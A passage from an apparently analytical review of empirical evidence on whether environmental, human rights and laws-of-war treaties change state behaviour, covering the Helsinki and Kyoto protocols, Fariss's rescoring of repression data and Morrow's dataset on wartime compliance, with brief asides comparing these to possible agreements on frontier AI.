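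There is a reasonable argument for the earlier date. The 1979 meeting was mainly about sulfur, and a government that expected 1980 to become the baseline had a reason to cut early, since the cuts would count toward its target. But no government had a target until 1985. The United States and Britain, two of the countries Isaksen used most often for comparison, had also joined the convention, though not the protocol. If the convention caused the early cuts, it should have affected those two countries as well. When she removed countries that had joined only the convention from the comparison, the average estimated reduction between 1980 and 1994 rose from 18 to 28 percent. This could be because the convention had also reduced emissions in the removed countries, or because the remaining ones, such as Chile and New Zealand, were a worse match.

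Selection is a more serious problem. Isaksen classified countries by whether they ratified the protocol, but they ratified it after most of the gap had opened. A government whose emissions had already fallen by 25 percent could easily promise a 30 percent cut, while one whose emissions had not fallen might stay out. Isaksen acknowledges this possibility.

Isaksen's main example, France, shows how it could happen. French sulfur emissions fell much faster after 1980 than those of its synthetic control. But the French government had decided in 1974 to build many nuclear power plants, and a large number of them opened in the early 1980s. Belgium and Sweden, which also joined the protocol, opened several reactors then too. Isaksen matched countries on the share of their energy that came from fossil fuels, but she used only the 1980 share and gave it just 0.5 percent of the weight.

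The Sofia and Geneva results are better evidence. Isaksen measured from the year before governments signed, and the gap kept widening afterwards. An earlier difference-in-differences study of the Sofia Protocol by Bratberg and colleagues found that members cut nitrogen oxides by about 2.1 percent a year more than non-members, or about 10 percent over five years, close to Isaksen's 11 percent. However, the European Community passed a law on large power plants in 1988 and later required catalytic converters in new cars. Isaksen thinks the protocol contributed to these laws, but European governments might have passed them anyway.

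None of Isaksen's estimates for individual countries was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The pooled estimates were significant at the 1 percent level, because most countries' emissions fell relative to their synthetic controls. But neighboring countries share fuel markets, recessions and policies, so their results are not independent. When she allowed for this, the Helsinki result was significant only at the 10 percent level, while the other two results remained significant.

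### Trends that absorb the effect

Another reason for the earlier null results is that some researchers gave each country its own time trend. This is meant to correct for differences that existed before the treaty, but it can also remove a real effect.

Suppose a member and a non-member both emit 100 units a year for three years. The member then joins a treaty and emits 90, 80 and 70, while the non-member stays at 100. The average cut is 20. A regression with a separate straight-line trend for each country estimates a cut of only 5. The member's trend line slopes down because of the cuts it made after joining, so the regression counts most of those cuts as part of the trend instead of an effect of the treaty.

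Isaksen repeated the approach of Aakvik and Tjøtta, who had found no effect of the Helsinki Protocol in 30 countries. Their start date of 1986 and choice of comparison countries explained some of the difference between their result and hers, but the trends explained most of it. When she added the trends to her own data, the effect vanished. This does not prove her right, because without the trends the same regression failed a basic check, as members' emissions were already on a different path before the start date.

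The Helsinki Protocol's successor, signed in Oslo in 1994, set a separate sulfur target for each country, but these targets may have been too easy to have much effect. Finus and Tjøtta calculated that they were very close to what each government would have chosen out of self-interest without a treaty.

### Kyoto and the emissions that moved abroad

In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, 37 industrialized countries agreed to bring their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012 about 5 percent below the 1990 level on average. Developing countries had no targets, and the United States never ratified it.

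Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, compared 40 countries' average emissions in 1997–2000 with those in 2004–2007, before and after most members ratified. To deal with selection, they used membership of the International Criminal Court as an instrument. Countries that joined the court were more likely to accept a Kyoto target, and joining a war crimes court should not itself affect a country's carbon dioxide emissions. They estimated that accepting a target had reduced emissions by about 7 percent. The instrument is imperfect because a government that likes international institutions may also favor climate policy for its own sake, in which case the estimate would still include some selection.

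Aichele and Felbermayr then asked whether the emissions had stopped or had moved to other countries. A country that closes a steel mill and imports the steel cuts its own emissions, but making the steel still causes emissions abroad, which is called leakage. To detect it, they calculated each country's carbon footprint, which is its domestic emissions plus the emissions from making its imports, minus those from making its exports.

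Aichele and Felbermayr found that domestic emissions fell in countries with Kyoto targets, but carbon footprints, which also count net carbon imports, did not. These countries' net carbon imports rose by 17 percentage points as a share of domestic emissions. Suppose a country emits 100 units at home and has net imports of 20, so its footprint is 120. If its domestic emissions fall by 7 percent to 93 and its net imports rise to 27, its footprint is still 120, but its net imports have risen from 20 to 29 percent of domestic emissions. The published version, *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), lowered the 17-point estimate to 14 and concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

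*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr 2011) studied trade between pairs of countries and estimated that countries with Kyoto targets had increased their carbon imports from countries without targets by about 8 percent.

China's entry into the WTO may also have increased these imports. China joined in December 2001, and most Kyoto members ratified the treaty in 2002. The share of world emissions from making traded goods stayed near 9 percent until then, but rose to 15 percent by 2007. Countries without targets also bought more from China, so comparing against them removes part of the problem. But if trade with China grew faster in Europe for other reasons, some of the apparent leakage had nothing to do with Kyoto. The lack of a statistically significant change in the footprint also does not show that leakage canceled the cuts exactly.

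Leakage is a risk for any agreement that leaves some countries out. Companies could respond to a strict agreement on frontier AI by training their models in a country that had not joined.

### Why studies of Kyoto disagree

Almer and Winkler argued in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2015; journal version 2017) that Kyoto had not cut emissions even in the countries with targets. They attributed the earlier estimates of a 7 to 10 percent cut to a bad comparison. Emissions in countries with targets had been fairly level since the 1980s, while emissions elsewhere were rising, and the gap widened quickly after 2000. A difference-in-differences estimate includes that widening in the treaty's effect, although much of it may reflect the growth of poorer economies.

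They built synthetic controls for 15 Western countries, first from other countries with high or upper-middle incomes and then from American states. The states were a good choice because they are rich, had no Kyoto targets, and received no money under the protocol for projects that reduced their emissions. Many other countries without targets did receive such money, which could have hidden an effect.

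Almer and Winkler found no lasting, statistically significant cut in emissions in any of the 15 countries. They got this result whether they measured from 1997, when governments adopted the protocol, from ratification, or from 2004, just before it entered into force. In their main results, the only significant cut in any year was in Belgium in 2005. The same method did detect a large change in Poland's emissions after the collapse of communism, so it can detect large effects.

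It is less clear that Almer and Winkler's method could detect a small effect. They tested each country separately, and counted a result as significant only if it stood out more than the results for all 19 untreated countries or states in a placebo test. Few countries would pass that test if the true effect were 7 percent. Isaksen's results for individual countries were not significant either, but her pooled results were. Pooling would not have shown that Kyoto cut emissions in Almer and Winkler's study, though, because average emissions in the 15 countries were, if anything, higher than in their synthetic controls.

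Some of the estimates are also hard to believe. In the comparison with American states, Norway's emissions in 2010 were an estimated 77 percent higher than they would have been without Kyoto. The protocol can't have caused that, so either the synthetic control was no longer a good guide by then or the data were flawed.

Nada Maamoun used a related method in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success* (2019) and found that Kyoto had reduced emissions by about 7 percent. Maamoun measured greenhouse gases together and estimated an average effect, while Almer and Winkler measured only carbon dioxide and tested countries one by one. Maamoun also counted Canada as a non-participant because it withdrew in 2011. Canada was going to miss its target, so excluding it from the treated group probably makes Kyoto look somewhat more effective. These choices are all defensible, and together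 they could easily account for a difference of a few percent.

Almer and Winkler also point out that none of these methods can measure Kyoto's effect on the world as a whole, because that would require comparison with a second Earth without the protocol. If the negotiations made every government more concerned about the climate, including those without targets, emissions may have fallen everywhere.

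### Kyoto, Paris and Kigali compared

Samuel Houskeeper of Princeton University applied one method to several agreements in the working paper *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*. The paper is undated, but Political Economy of International Organization's *Program of the 17th Annual Conference* lists it for January 2025. Houskeeper had made the same argument in a 2024 dissertation, *Three Essays on the International Politics of Climate Change*.

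Houskeeper found that rich democracies were much more likely than other countries to accept a target under the Kyoto Protocol, and that countries more vulnerable to climate change were less likely to. Rich democracies might have cut emissions anyway, for instance to reduce smog or save energy, so Houskeeper estimated Kyoto's effect with and without controls for income and democracy.

The second case is the Paris Agreement of 2015. Every member made some pledge, which leaves no good group of outsiders for comparison, so Houskeeper compared countries that had made strict pledges with those that had made looser ones. A strict pledge was an unconditional promise to reduce total emissions of nearly all greenhouse gases. China's pledge did not qualify because it covered only carbon dioxide and was relative to the size of its economy.

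The third case is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Companies had adopted these gases in refrigerators and air conditioners to replace chemicals that destroy ozone, but HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Houskeeper compared developed countries, which had to act first, with the rest.

The estimates below are percentages of the 1990 level. The intervals follow from the standard errors in the paper.

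| Agreement | Gases | Estimated effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, without controls | All greenhouse gases | −25 | −39 to −12 |
| Kyoto, with controls | All greenhouse gases | +1 | −16 to +18 |
| Paris, with controls | All greenhouse gases | −1 | −8 to +5 |
| Kigali, with controls | HFCs | −12 | −18 to −5 |

Houskeeper concludes that neither Kyoto nor Paris led to any reduction in emissions. The table doesn't support so strong a claim about Kyoto, because the interval includes the 7 percent cut that Maamoun found, and even a cut twice as large. Without controls for the kind of country that joined, Kyoto appears to have cut emissions greatly, but this apparent effect disappears when they are included. The controls may also remove a little of the treaty's real effect. For example, if climate policy slowed a country's economic growth, controlling for income would hide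 part of the policy's effect on emissions.

The targets also varied a lot. Germany had to cut its emissions by 21 percent, while Portugal could increase them by 27 percent. Russia and Ukraine could emit about as much as in 1990, which required no effort because their economies had shrunk so much. An average over all these countries is therefore a poor measure of what the strict targets achieved.

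The Paris interval is narrower, so a large early effect is unlikely, at least in countries with strict pledges relative to the others. But if the agreement also led China or India to act, this comparison would not capture that effect. The data end in 2022, while many of the pledges were for 2030, and a small gap between the two groups opened in the later years. The United States, which Houskeeper counts among the countries with strict pledges, announced in 2017 that it would leave. It was outside the agreement for a few months from November 2020 and left again in January 2026.

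### How strong is the Kigali result?

Houskeeper uses Kigali partly to test the method. If the same model detects an effect for one treaty, a flaw in the model is less likely to explain why it detects none for Kyoto and Paris. The proposed explanation for the difference is that Kigali can deny benefits to states that stay out or break the rules, while Kyoto and Paris can't.

The result is encouraging, but the model predicted HFC emissions much less accurately than total greenhouse gas emissions. Its typical error was about 21 percent of the 1990 level for HFCs, compared with about 4 percent in the Kyoto and Paris analyses. Averaging over 40 countries reduces this error, but the estimated effect is only 12 percent. The paper's appendix also lists identical country weights for Kigali and Kyoto. This is probably a copying mistake, but it means readers can't check the synthetic control.

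The size of the effect is also easy to misread, because a cut equal to 12 percent of the 1990 level would be a smaller share of emissions in 2019. Use of HFCs rose steadily after the Montreal Protocol restricted the chemicals they replaced.

European law is probably the most important alternative explanation. The European Union began to reduce the supply of HFCs in 2015, before governments agreed on Kigali, and made a particularly large cut in 2018. Many of the countries in Houskeeper's treated group are EU members. The gap between the treated group and its synthetic control opened after Kigali entered into force in 2019, but it would have opened at about the same time if European law had been the cause. Kigali's ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the agreement begins only in 2033, so any effect of the ban before 2022 must have come from companies and governments preparing for it.

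HFCs are also easier to cut than carbon dioxide. They make up a small part of greenhouse gas emissions, and companies already had substitutes for many uses. If Kigali did work better than Kyoto, the lower cost of the cuts may be as much of the reason as the design of the treaty.

### Ozone and hazardous waste

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is often called the most successful environmental treaty, and its members have ended nearly all production of the chemicals it first restricted. It is hard to estimate how much of this the treaty caused, because every country has joined and there are no non-members left to compare them with.

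*The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), by the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, examined the early years. Many governments had cut emissions of these chemicals in the late 1980s, before the protocol required them to do much. The pattern of cuts fitted a model in which each country acts in its own interest, and Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the protocol had largely written down what governments were already prepared to do. This is a fair challenge to the early treaty, which required industrial countries to cut consumption by only half. It is much weaker evidence about the later amendments, under which members agreed to eliminate the chemicals entirely and developing countries accepted the same goal. By then, companies had developed substitutes, perhaps partly because the treaty had guaranteed a market for them. If so, the treaty reduced the cost of complying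 with it, and a statistical model that treats this cost as independent of the treaty will underestimate the treaty's effect.

The Basel Convention of 1989, which regulates trade in hazardous waste, is easier to study because each waste shipment has a sender and a receiver. Researchers can compare shipments between the same two countries over time, as they do for trade agreements. In *Waste of Effort?* (2014), Derek Kellenberg and Arik Levinson found almost no evidence that countries shipped less waste because of the convention or a later amendment that bans shipments from rich countries to poorer ones.

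This design avoids many of the problems in studies of emissions, so the null result deserves more weight than most. But the original convention mainly required exporters to get the receiving government's consent and did not ban most trade in waste, so a country could follow the rules without shipping any less. The convention might also have made the trade safer, which data on quantities would not show.

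## Do human rights treaties reduce repression?

Nobody has shown that human rights treaties reduce repression in the average country that ratifies them. The treaties may help where people can use them against their own government, but researchers disagree about where that is. They also disagree about whether governments have become less repressive since the 1980s, because the organizations that report on repression have probably become stricter.

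### Why other states seldom enforce these treaties

Reciprocity barely helps enforce human rights treaties, because other states lose little when a government abuses its own citizens. Neumayer (2005), in *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?*, adds that abusive governments often treat foreigners, especially those from powerful Western countries, better than their own citizens to keep those countries uninterested.

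Investors put little pressure on abusive governments either. A government that breaks its promise under IMF Article VIII may scare away foreign business, but Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, saw no comparable market penalty for violating human rights. Human rights treaties are therefore a hard test of international law. If they led governments to treat their citizens better, a legal promise would have changed conduct even though other states had little to gain from enforcing it.

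Between 1965 and 1989, the United Nations adopted six main human rights treaties, covering racial discrimination, civil and political rights, economic and social rights, discrimination against women, torture, and children's rights. By 2001, each had between 124 and 191 members. A committee monitors each treaty but cannot punish a state that breaks it. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) notes that Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, and that abuses there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Iraq had ratified five by 1994, when Amnesty International reported extreme and systematic repression there. These cases show that ratification does not guarantee good conduct, but two cases can't show whether it reduces repression on average.

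### How researchers score repression

Governments hide torture and secret killings, so nobody has a reliable count of either. Most researchers rely instead on the annual country reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, which academic coders turn into numbers.

The Cingranelli-Richards project, known as CIRI, scores each country from 0 to 2 on torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and killings outside the law. A 0 means the reports describe frequent abuse, and a 2 means they describe none. Researchers often add the four scores into an index from 0 to 8. A country with some torture (1), frequent political imprisonment (0), no disappearances (2) and some killings (1) would get a 4. So would a country with frequent torture and frequent killings but no political prisoners or disappearances. The Political Terror Scale, the other common measure, runs from 1 to 5, where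 5 is the worst.

These scores cover physical safety and political imprisonment, but not freedom of speech or religion. They also describe what monitors reported, which may differ from what governments did.

### Countries that ratified and scored worse

According to Chilton and Posner, Linda Camp Keith did an early study of 178 countries from 1976 to 1993 and found that ratifying the covenant on civil and political rights had not improved any of four measures of rights.

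Hathaway then compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years, using measures of genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better ratings than the others. But after controlling for other influences on human rights, she found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices, and several seemed to be associated with worse ones. In full democracies, however, ratification was associated with better practices.

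Hathaway suggested that ratifying can be an easy substitute for reform. A government under pressure to stop torture can join the torture convention, accept the praise and keep torturing, because few people will check. She also gave two less alarming explanations. Governments with bad records may be more inclined to ratify, or monitors may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied repression from 1976 to 1999 and argued that governments often became more repressive after ratifying human rights treaties, because ratification gave them a respectable image to hide behind. They also found that international campaigners improved governments' conduct, and argued that campaigners could hold a government even to an empty promise. If that is right, a model that measures the campaigners' influence separately will understate what the treaties achieved,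 because some of that influence came from the treaties.

### Who can use a treaty against a government?

Other researchers tested whether the effect of ratification depends on domestic politics. Neumayer found that ratification was more likely to improve human rights in more democratic countries, and in countries whose citizens took part in more international non-governmental organizations. In very autocratic countries with a weak civil society, ratification had no effect or was sometimes associated with more abuse.

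Simmons reached a somewhat different result in her 2009 book, *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. Chilton and Posner report that she studied 13 treaties and found that seven were associated with better practices, but mostly in countries that had been neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies since the Second World War. This fits her theory that treaties work through courts and campaigners. People in stable democracies already have most of the rights the treaties promise, and people in stable autocracies cannot safely demand them.

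Courts also need evidence to enforce a treaty. Yonatan Lupu found in 2013 that the covenant on civil and political rights had improved freedoms that courts can readily enforce, such as freedom of speech and religion, but had not made people physically safer. The closing of a newspaper is public, but police who torture a prisoner can deny it, and the only witnesses may be other police officers. A study that measures only torture and killing would miss the gains Lupu found.

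In *Treaties, Tenure, and Torture* (2013), Courtenay Conrad and Emily Ritter argued that a treaty's effect also depends on how secure a leader is in office. A leader who might soon lose power has a strong reason to crush protest, whatever the courts may do later. Secure leaders have less to fear from protesters, so the risk of ending up in court matters more to them. They found that the torture convention improved the protection of rights under secure leaders and had no effect under insecure ones.

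This is hard to reconcile with the findings on democracy, because elected leaders often have less secure jobs than dictators. Conrad and Ritter later argued in their book *Contentious Compliance* that treaties work best against the most repressive governments (reported in Entman 2019, *Human rights treaties benefit the world's most oppressed*). Neumayer had found nearly the opposite. Repressive governments have the most room to improve, but they are also the most able to silence anyone who cites a treaty.

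Chilton and Posner warn that researchers who look for an effect under enough conditions will eventually find one by chance. The findings on democracy deserve somewhat more trust than the others, because several researchers reached them in separate studies.

### Have the monitors become stricter?

All of these studies depend on scores whose meaning may change from one decade to the next. Suppose a country's police torture 1,000 people in 1985 and monitors learn of 100 cases. In 2005, the police torture 500 people, but there are more monitors, who learn of 200 cases. If the country ratified the torture convention in 1995, the convention will seem to have made torture worse, even though torture fell by half.

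In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argued that stricter monitoring had hidden a worldwide improvement in human rights. Average scores had barely changed in 35 years, even though democracy had spread. In his view, monitors had begun to look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. For example, Guatemalan forces often made opponents disappear in the 1960s and 1970s, but Amnesty International did not document this until 1976. In 1999, the European Court of Human Rights said that it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously treated as less serious.

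The State Department's reports on Guatemala also grew:

| Year of report | Words on torture | CIRI torture score |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 329 | 0 (frequent) |
| 1991 | 562 | 1 (some) |
| 2001 | 3,669 | 0 (frequent) |

The lower score in 2001 might mean that torture had increased, or only that the State Department knew more about it.

To separate these possibilities, Fariss treated a country's true respect for physical safety as a hidden quantity that shows up imperfectly in 13 different measures. For a measure such as the CIRI torture score, a simplified version of his model is

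probability of the worst score = F(α − βθ)

Here θ is the country's true level of respect in that year, β is how closely the measure follows θ, and α is a threshold that reflects how strict the monitors are. The function F(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability.

Suppose that β is 1 and a country's true level of respect is 1. If α is −1, the probability of the worst score is F(−2), or 12 percent. If monitors become stricter and α rises to 1, the probability rises to F(0), or 50 percent, even though the true level of respect has not changed.

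The earlier scores assumed α never changes. Fariss let it change each year for the measures based on monitors' reports. But those reports alone cannot show whether monitors became stricter or governments became worse, because when β is 1, raising α by 1 has the same effect as lowering θ by 1. He therefore added five measures of extreme events, such as genocide, mass killing and political executions. Scholars revise these records when new evidence appears, so he assumed the standard behind them had stayed constant. If mass killing becomes rarer while the scores from monitors' reports stay flat, the model attributes the difference to stricter monitors.

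With this correction, respect for physical safety declined until the late 1970s and then improved. Fariss ran the same regression on corrected and uncorrected scores, controlling for democracy, income, population and the country's previous level of respect. Members of the torture convention did worse than other countries in the uncorrected scores but better in the corrected ones, though the corrected result was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

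Fariss noted that governments that respect human rights may be more likely to ratify, that the convention may improve their conduct, or both, so he did not present the positive correlation as proof that the convention works. In a later paper, *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (2017), he found a positive correlation for other UN treaties too. The correction is a good reason to doubt that ratification makes governments worse. It may also help explain why the 2022 review of treaties associated the children's rights convention with worse human rights practices.

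### The objection about mass killings

David Cingranelli, who helped create the CIRI scores, and Mikhail Filippov disputed the correction. They argued that Fariss had given too much weight to rare events such as genocide, and that human rights had not really improved. Fariss replied in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* that records of mass killing enter the corrected and uncorrected models in the same way. The only difference is that the corrected model lets the thresholds for the reports change. He also pointed out that average CIRI scores for political imprisonment and disappearances had improved even without a correction.

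The reply answers the criticism about weights, but part of the objection still holds. The model relies on records of extreme events to distinguish stricter monitoring from worse government behavior. If governments stopped mass killing but tortured as many prisoners as before, the model could wrongly attribute the difference between the two kinds of abuse to a change in monitoring. Some governments switch to less visible methods as they become more democratic.

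Three political scientists published two further tests in 2023. They trained computer models to predict a country's score from the text of its report, using ten years of reports for each model. They then used each model to predict the scores for 2012 to 2016. The models trained on later reports were 20 to 30 percent more accurate than those trained on early ones, and the early models gave more lenient scores than the human coders did. If the link between text and score had stayed the same, the early models should have been as accurate as the later ones.

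The standard changed most for torture and political imprisonment, and little or not at all for killings and disappearances. This supports Fariss's general argument but conflicts with his finding that the standard for political imprisonment had not changed, which he used to help anchor his model.

The other test was an experiment on whether the coders had become stricter. In 2016, coders for the Political Terror Scale scored about 200 reports from 2005, mixed with new reports and with the dates removed. More than two-thirds of the old reports received the same score as in 2006. Of the rest, 38 received a lower (better) score and 21 a higher one, and the average difference was not statistically significant. So the coders probably had not become stricter over those ten years, which suggests the change was in the reports.

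Political Science Now's *How do new technologies make tracking human rights over time more complicated?* describes a study by Park, Greene and Colaresi, which also found that monitors' reports became more detailed as more information became available. None of this work shows how much torture took place, so it cannot confirm the size of Fariss's correction.

An agreement on frontier AI could create the same problem if it required companies to report dangerous failures. Reported failures might rise after it took effect even if actual failures fell.

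### Improvements that began before ratification

If Fariss is right that human rights have been improving, a positive correlation between treaties and human rights becomes easier to explain without any treaty effect. Suppose a country's score rises by 0.1 every year for 20 years, and it ratifies a treaty at the end of the tenth year. Its average score will be one point higher in the ten years after ratification than in the ten years before, even if the treaty had no effect.

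Chilton and Posner argue that this accounts for much of the positive evidence. They plotted countries' human rights scores for the ten years before and after they ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, the torture convention and the women's convention. Where scores improved, they had generally begun to improve before ratification and did not visibly improve faster afterwards. Countries' records also change slowly. Their corrected scores in 1980, before the torture convention existed, account for 56 percent of the variation between countries' scores in 2000.

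Chilton and Posner then paired the three treaties with suitable outcomes, which gave seven combinations. A simple comparison of years with and without ratification showed a significant improvement in five of the seven. They also tried five methods that allow for countries' past records or for gradual change. Of the 35 estimates these produced, only five were positive and statistically significant at the 10 percent level, compared with about two expected by chance alone.

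To check those five estimates, they gave every country a random ratification date 1,000 times, each time keeping the real number of ratifications in each year. Four of the five real estimates were not among the most extreme 10 percent of the random ones. The exception was the apparent effect of the women's convention on women's political rights, which was among the most extreme 10 percent but not the most extreme 5 percent.

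Chilton and Posner's argument is strongest for the women's convention, because nearly every country ratified it within a few years. Researchers who study it are mostly comparing the world before the 1980s with the world after, and women's rights had been improving since long before then. Chilton and Posner also note that Fariss's corrected scores correlate with ratification of treaties that have little to do with repression, which suggests that a shared trend explains at least part of the correlation. They also cite evidence that constitutional bans on torture, which should bind a government more directly than a treaty, are not associated with less torture.

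These tests could still miss real effects. One method gave each country its own time trend, which can absorb a gradual treaty effect, as it did in studies of sulfur emissions. Another mainly detects changes soon after ratification, but reforming a police force takes longer. Some governments may also improve their conduct in preparation for ratification. Chilton and Posner did not test whether effects depend on democracy or courts, and for the civil and political rights covenant they measured repression, not freedom of speech or religion. Their results therefore do not contradict Lupu's, but they do show that a positive correlation between ratification and physical safety is weak evidence that the treaty made people safer.

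### A lottery for human rights reviews

Nobody can assign treaties at random, but the United Nations used a lottery to schedule its human rights reviews. Since 2008, every member state has had to undergo the Universal Periodic Review, a regular review by other states. Campaigners submit reports beforehand, and diplomats question the government's delegation for three and a half hours. The diplomats cannot fine the government or take away trade benefits, penalties that some trade agreements with human rights conditions allow.

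The UN held the lottery in September 2007, with a fixed number of places for each region in each session. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, used it to compare states that faced a review in a given year with other states and other years, from 2008 to 2020. A government could not easily choose a convenient year, so selection is much less of a problem than in studies of ratification.

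The table shows how often governments took each step in a given year:

| Step | No review that year | Review that year |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty for political opponents | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| New trials of officials for human rights abuses | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| New truth commission | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Schmidt's explanation is that governments take steps that look good and avoid those that might expose more abuse. Releasing prisoners or starting a trial can impress other diplomats, while a truth commission may uncover crimes those diplomats did not know about. The effects on amnesties and truth commissions were clearest where courts placed few limits on the government. That fits poorly with the theory that treaties need strong courts to work, although leaders who don't need a judge's approval can release prisoners in time for a review.

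The estimates are less secure because the lottery did not set every review date. States that belonged to the UN Human Rights Council received their dates partly according to when their terms ended, which fixed the year for 56 of them. When Schmidt kept those years fixed and simulated the rest of the lottery, the result for amnesties held up, but the results for trials and truth commissions weakened. The drop in truth commissions also rests on very few cases, since governments created only one in a review year, when about seven would have been normal.

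Schmidt's main example comes from Israel's review in October 2013, when Israel announced that it would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. Schmidt sees this partly as a response to pressure from the review, which Israel had skipped in January. But the Israeli delegation linked the release to its negotiations with the Palestinians, so it might have happened without that pressure.

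Reviews had no detectable effect on torture, political killings or overall repression. Schmidt argues that ministers can order an amnesty quickly but have much less control over how police and prison guards behave. This is plausible, but the measure of overall repression was a version of Fariss's corrected score. Each year's estimate depends partly on the previous year's, so the score is poorly suited to detecting a change that lasts only one year.

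The effects on amnesties, trials and truth commissions appeared only in the year of the review. Governments may have taken steps they would not otherwise have taken, or they may have moved planned ones to the review year, when they would be more useful. The lottery also cannot show how governments would behave without any UN monitoring, because every state had to undergo a review and chance affected only the year.

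## Do treaties on the laws of war restrain armies?

Reciprocity should make treaties on the laws of war easier to enforce than human rights treaties, because if a government kills prisoners of war, the enemy may do the same. There is fairly good evidence that enemies respond to each other's conduct. It is much less clear that ratifying a treaty changes how they fight, and the main study of civilian deaths found no effect.

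### What the treaties require

Most of the rules come from conventions that governments agreed at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 and at Geneva between 1906 and 1949. An army must not kill soldiers who surrender, attack people under a flag of truce or take reprisals against the wounded. Chilton explains in *Gaming the Laws of War* that captors must give prisoners food, shelter and clothing.

A Hague declaration of 1899 banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread harmful gases, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned any use of chemical or biological weapons in war. Civilians had much less protection until the fourth Geneva Convention of 1949. A draft convention of 1938 would have outlawed the bombing of civilians, but no government signed it.

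### How researchers scored armies

*Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) introduced a dataset on wars between states, from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and Jo split each war into pairs of enemies and scored each side's compliance separately, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another. The dataset covers nine issues: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, the wounded, and declarations of war.

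The coders relied mainly on historians' accounts. They graded the severity of violations from 1 (none) to 4 (many major ones) and their frequency from 1 (none) to 4 (so common that the army was ignoring the rule). James Morrow then multiplied the two grades, so an army that committed some major violations (3) but rarely (2) would score 6. He analyzed the results in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and in a 2014 book, *Order within Anarchy*. The estimates below come mostly from the book's draft chapters, titled *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), and the printed figures may differ slightly.

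| Level of compliance | Score | Typical conduct | Share of 947 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | No reported violations | 41% |
| High | 4 to 8 | Minor violations, or rare major ones | 32% |
| Low | 9 to 12 | Frequent major violations | 21% |
| Noncompliance | 16 | Many major violations, with the rule ignored | 6% |

The second label, "high" compliance, is generous, because 266 of the 306 cases that received it included major violations, a category that covers shooting prisoners on the battlefield. The coders also judged every war by the most recent rules, so an army could score badly for conduct in 1914 that broke a rule governments wrote in 1949. Morrow thinks this made little difference because the basic principles had changed little.

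### Enemies tend to behave alike

The two enemies were at the same level of compliance in 54 percent of cases, compared with the 33 percent expected if their conduct had been unrelated. In 93 percent of cases they were at the same level or one level apart. This is weaker evidence that their conduct was related, because there are only four levels and about 78 percent of cases would have matched that closely by chance.

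Some of the matches between enemies' conduct also reflect the issue involved. Neither side used chemical weapons in 79 pairs of enemies, and these make up more than half of all the pairs in which both sides complied fully. But enemies' conduct was still linked when Morrow controlled for the issue, the intensity of the fighting and the balance of power.

The timing also suggests retaliation. Once one side had committed its first violation on an issue, the other had an almost five-in-six chance of committing one within five days. The chance of a first violation in the opening month of a war was only about 15 percent. However, a large battle can give both armies their first opportunity to kill prisoners, so a quick second violation is not always a response to the first.

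When both armies in a war behave badly, retaliation is a likelier explanation than the general brutality of the war. If general brutality were the cause, one side's abuse of prisoners should also go with the other side's abuse of civilians. Morrow tested 28 such combinations of issues and found five correlations that were significant at the 10 percent level, two of them negative. Chance alone would produce about three. The test is weak, though, because the model had already allowed for the intensity of the war.

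### Does ratification strengthen reciprocity?

Retaliation can deter violations only if the enemy knows what will provoke it. Morrow (2014) argues that ratification helps by creating a "common conjecture", a shared expectation that both sides will follow the rules if war breaks out.

The killing of American prisoners at Fukuoka, Japan, shows what can happen without a treaty. On August 15, 1945, just after the emperor announced the surrender, Japanese officers there beheaded 17 captured airmen. A Japanese law of 1942 treated air raids on Japan as violations of international law, punishable by death. One of the officers later testified that the law was meant to deter further raids. But the two governments had never agreed on which raids were illegal, and an American commission convicted the officers of murder.

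Simple comparisons show little benefit from ratification. When both sides had ratified the latest treaty on an issue, states complied fully in 42 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent of all other cases. After adding control variables, Morrow estimated that a democracy's response to enemy violations was 26 percent stronger when both sides had ratified than when neither had. For other governments it was 43 percent stronger. Responses were weakest when a state had ratified but its enemy had not.

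These estimates are probably too high, because the model treats each side's conduct as a cause of the other's without allowing for the reverse effect. In a technical companion chapter, Morrow used instrumental variables to correct for this and concluded that ratification by both sides roughly doubled each side's response to the other's conduct.

The doubling is less convincing than it looks. It comes from comparing separate models, and the one with the larger estimate assumes that states do not respond to violations unless both sides have ratified. If states actually respond equally in all wars, that model's estimate for the cases where both had ratified can include the response from all the other cases too. Cases where both had ratified were about half of the total, so the estimated response could be about twice its true size.

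Morrow also reports that on issues where commanders control most violations, both sides complied fully in 57 percent of pairs when both had ratified, and in 37 percent when neither had. But 80 of the 119 pairs in which neither had ratified concern aerial bombing, for which there was no treaty to ratify. Without them, the rate for that group rises from 37 to 62 percent, and the apparent benefit of ratification disappears.

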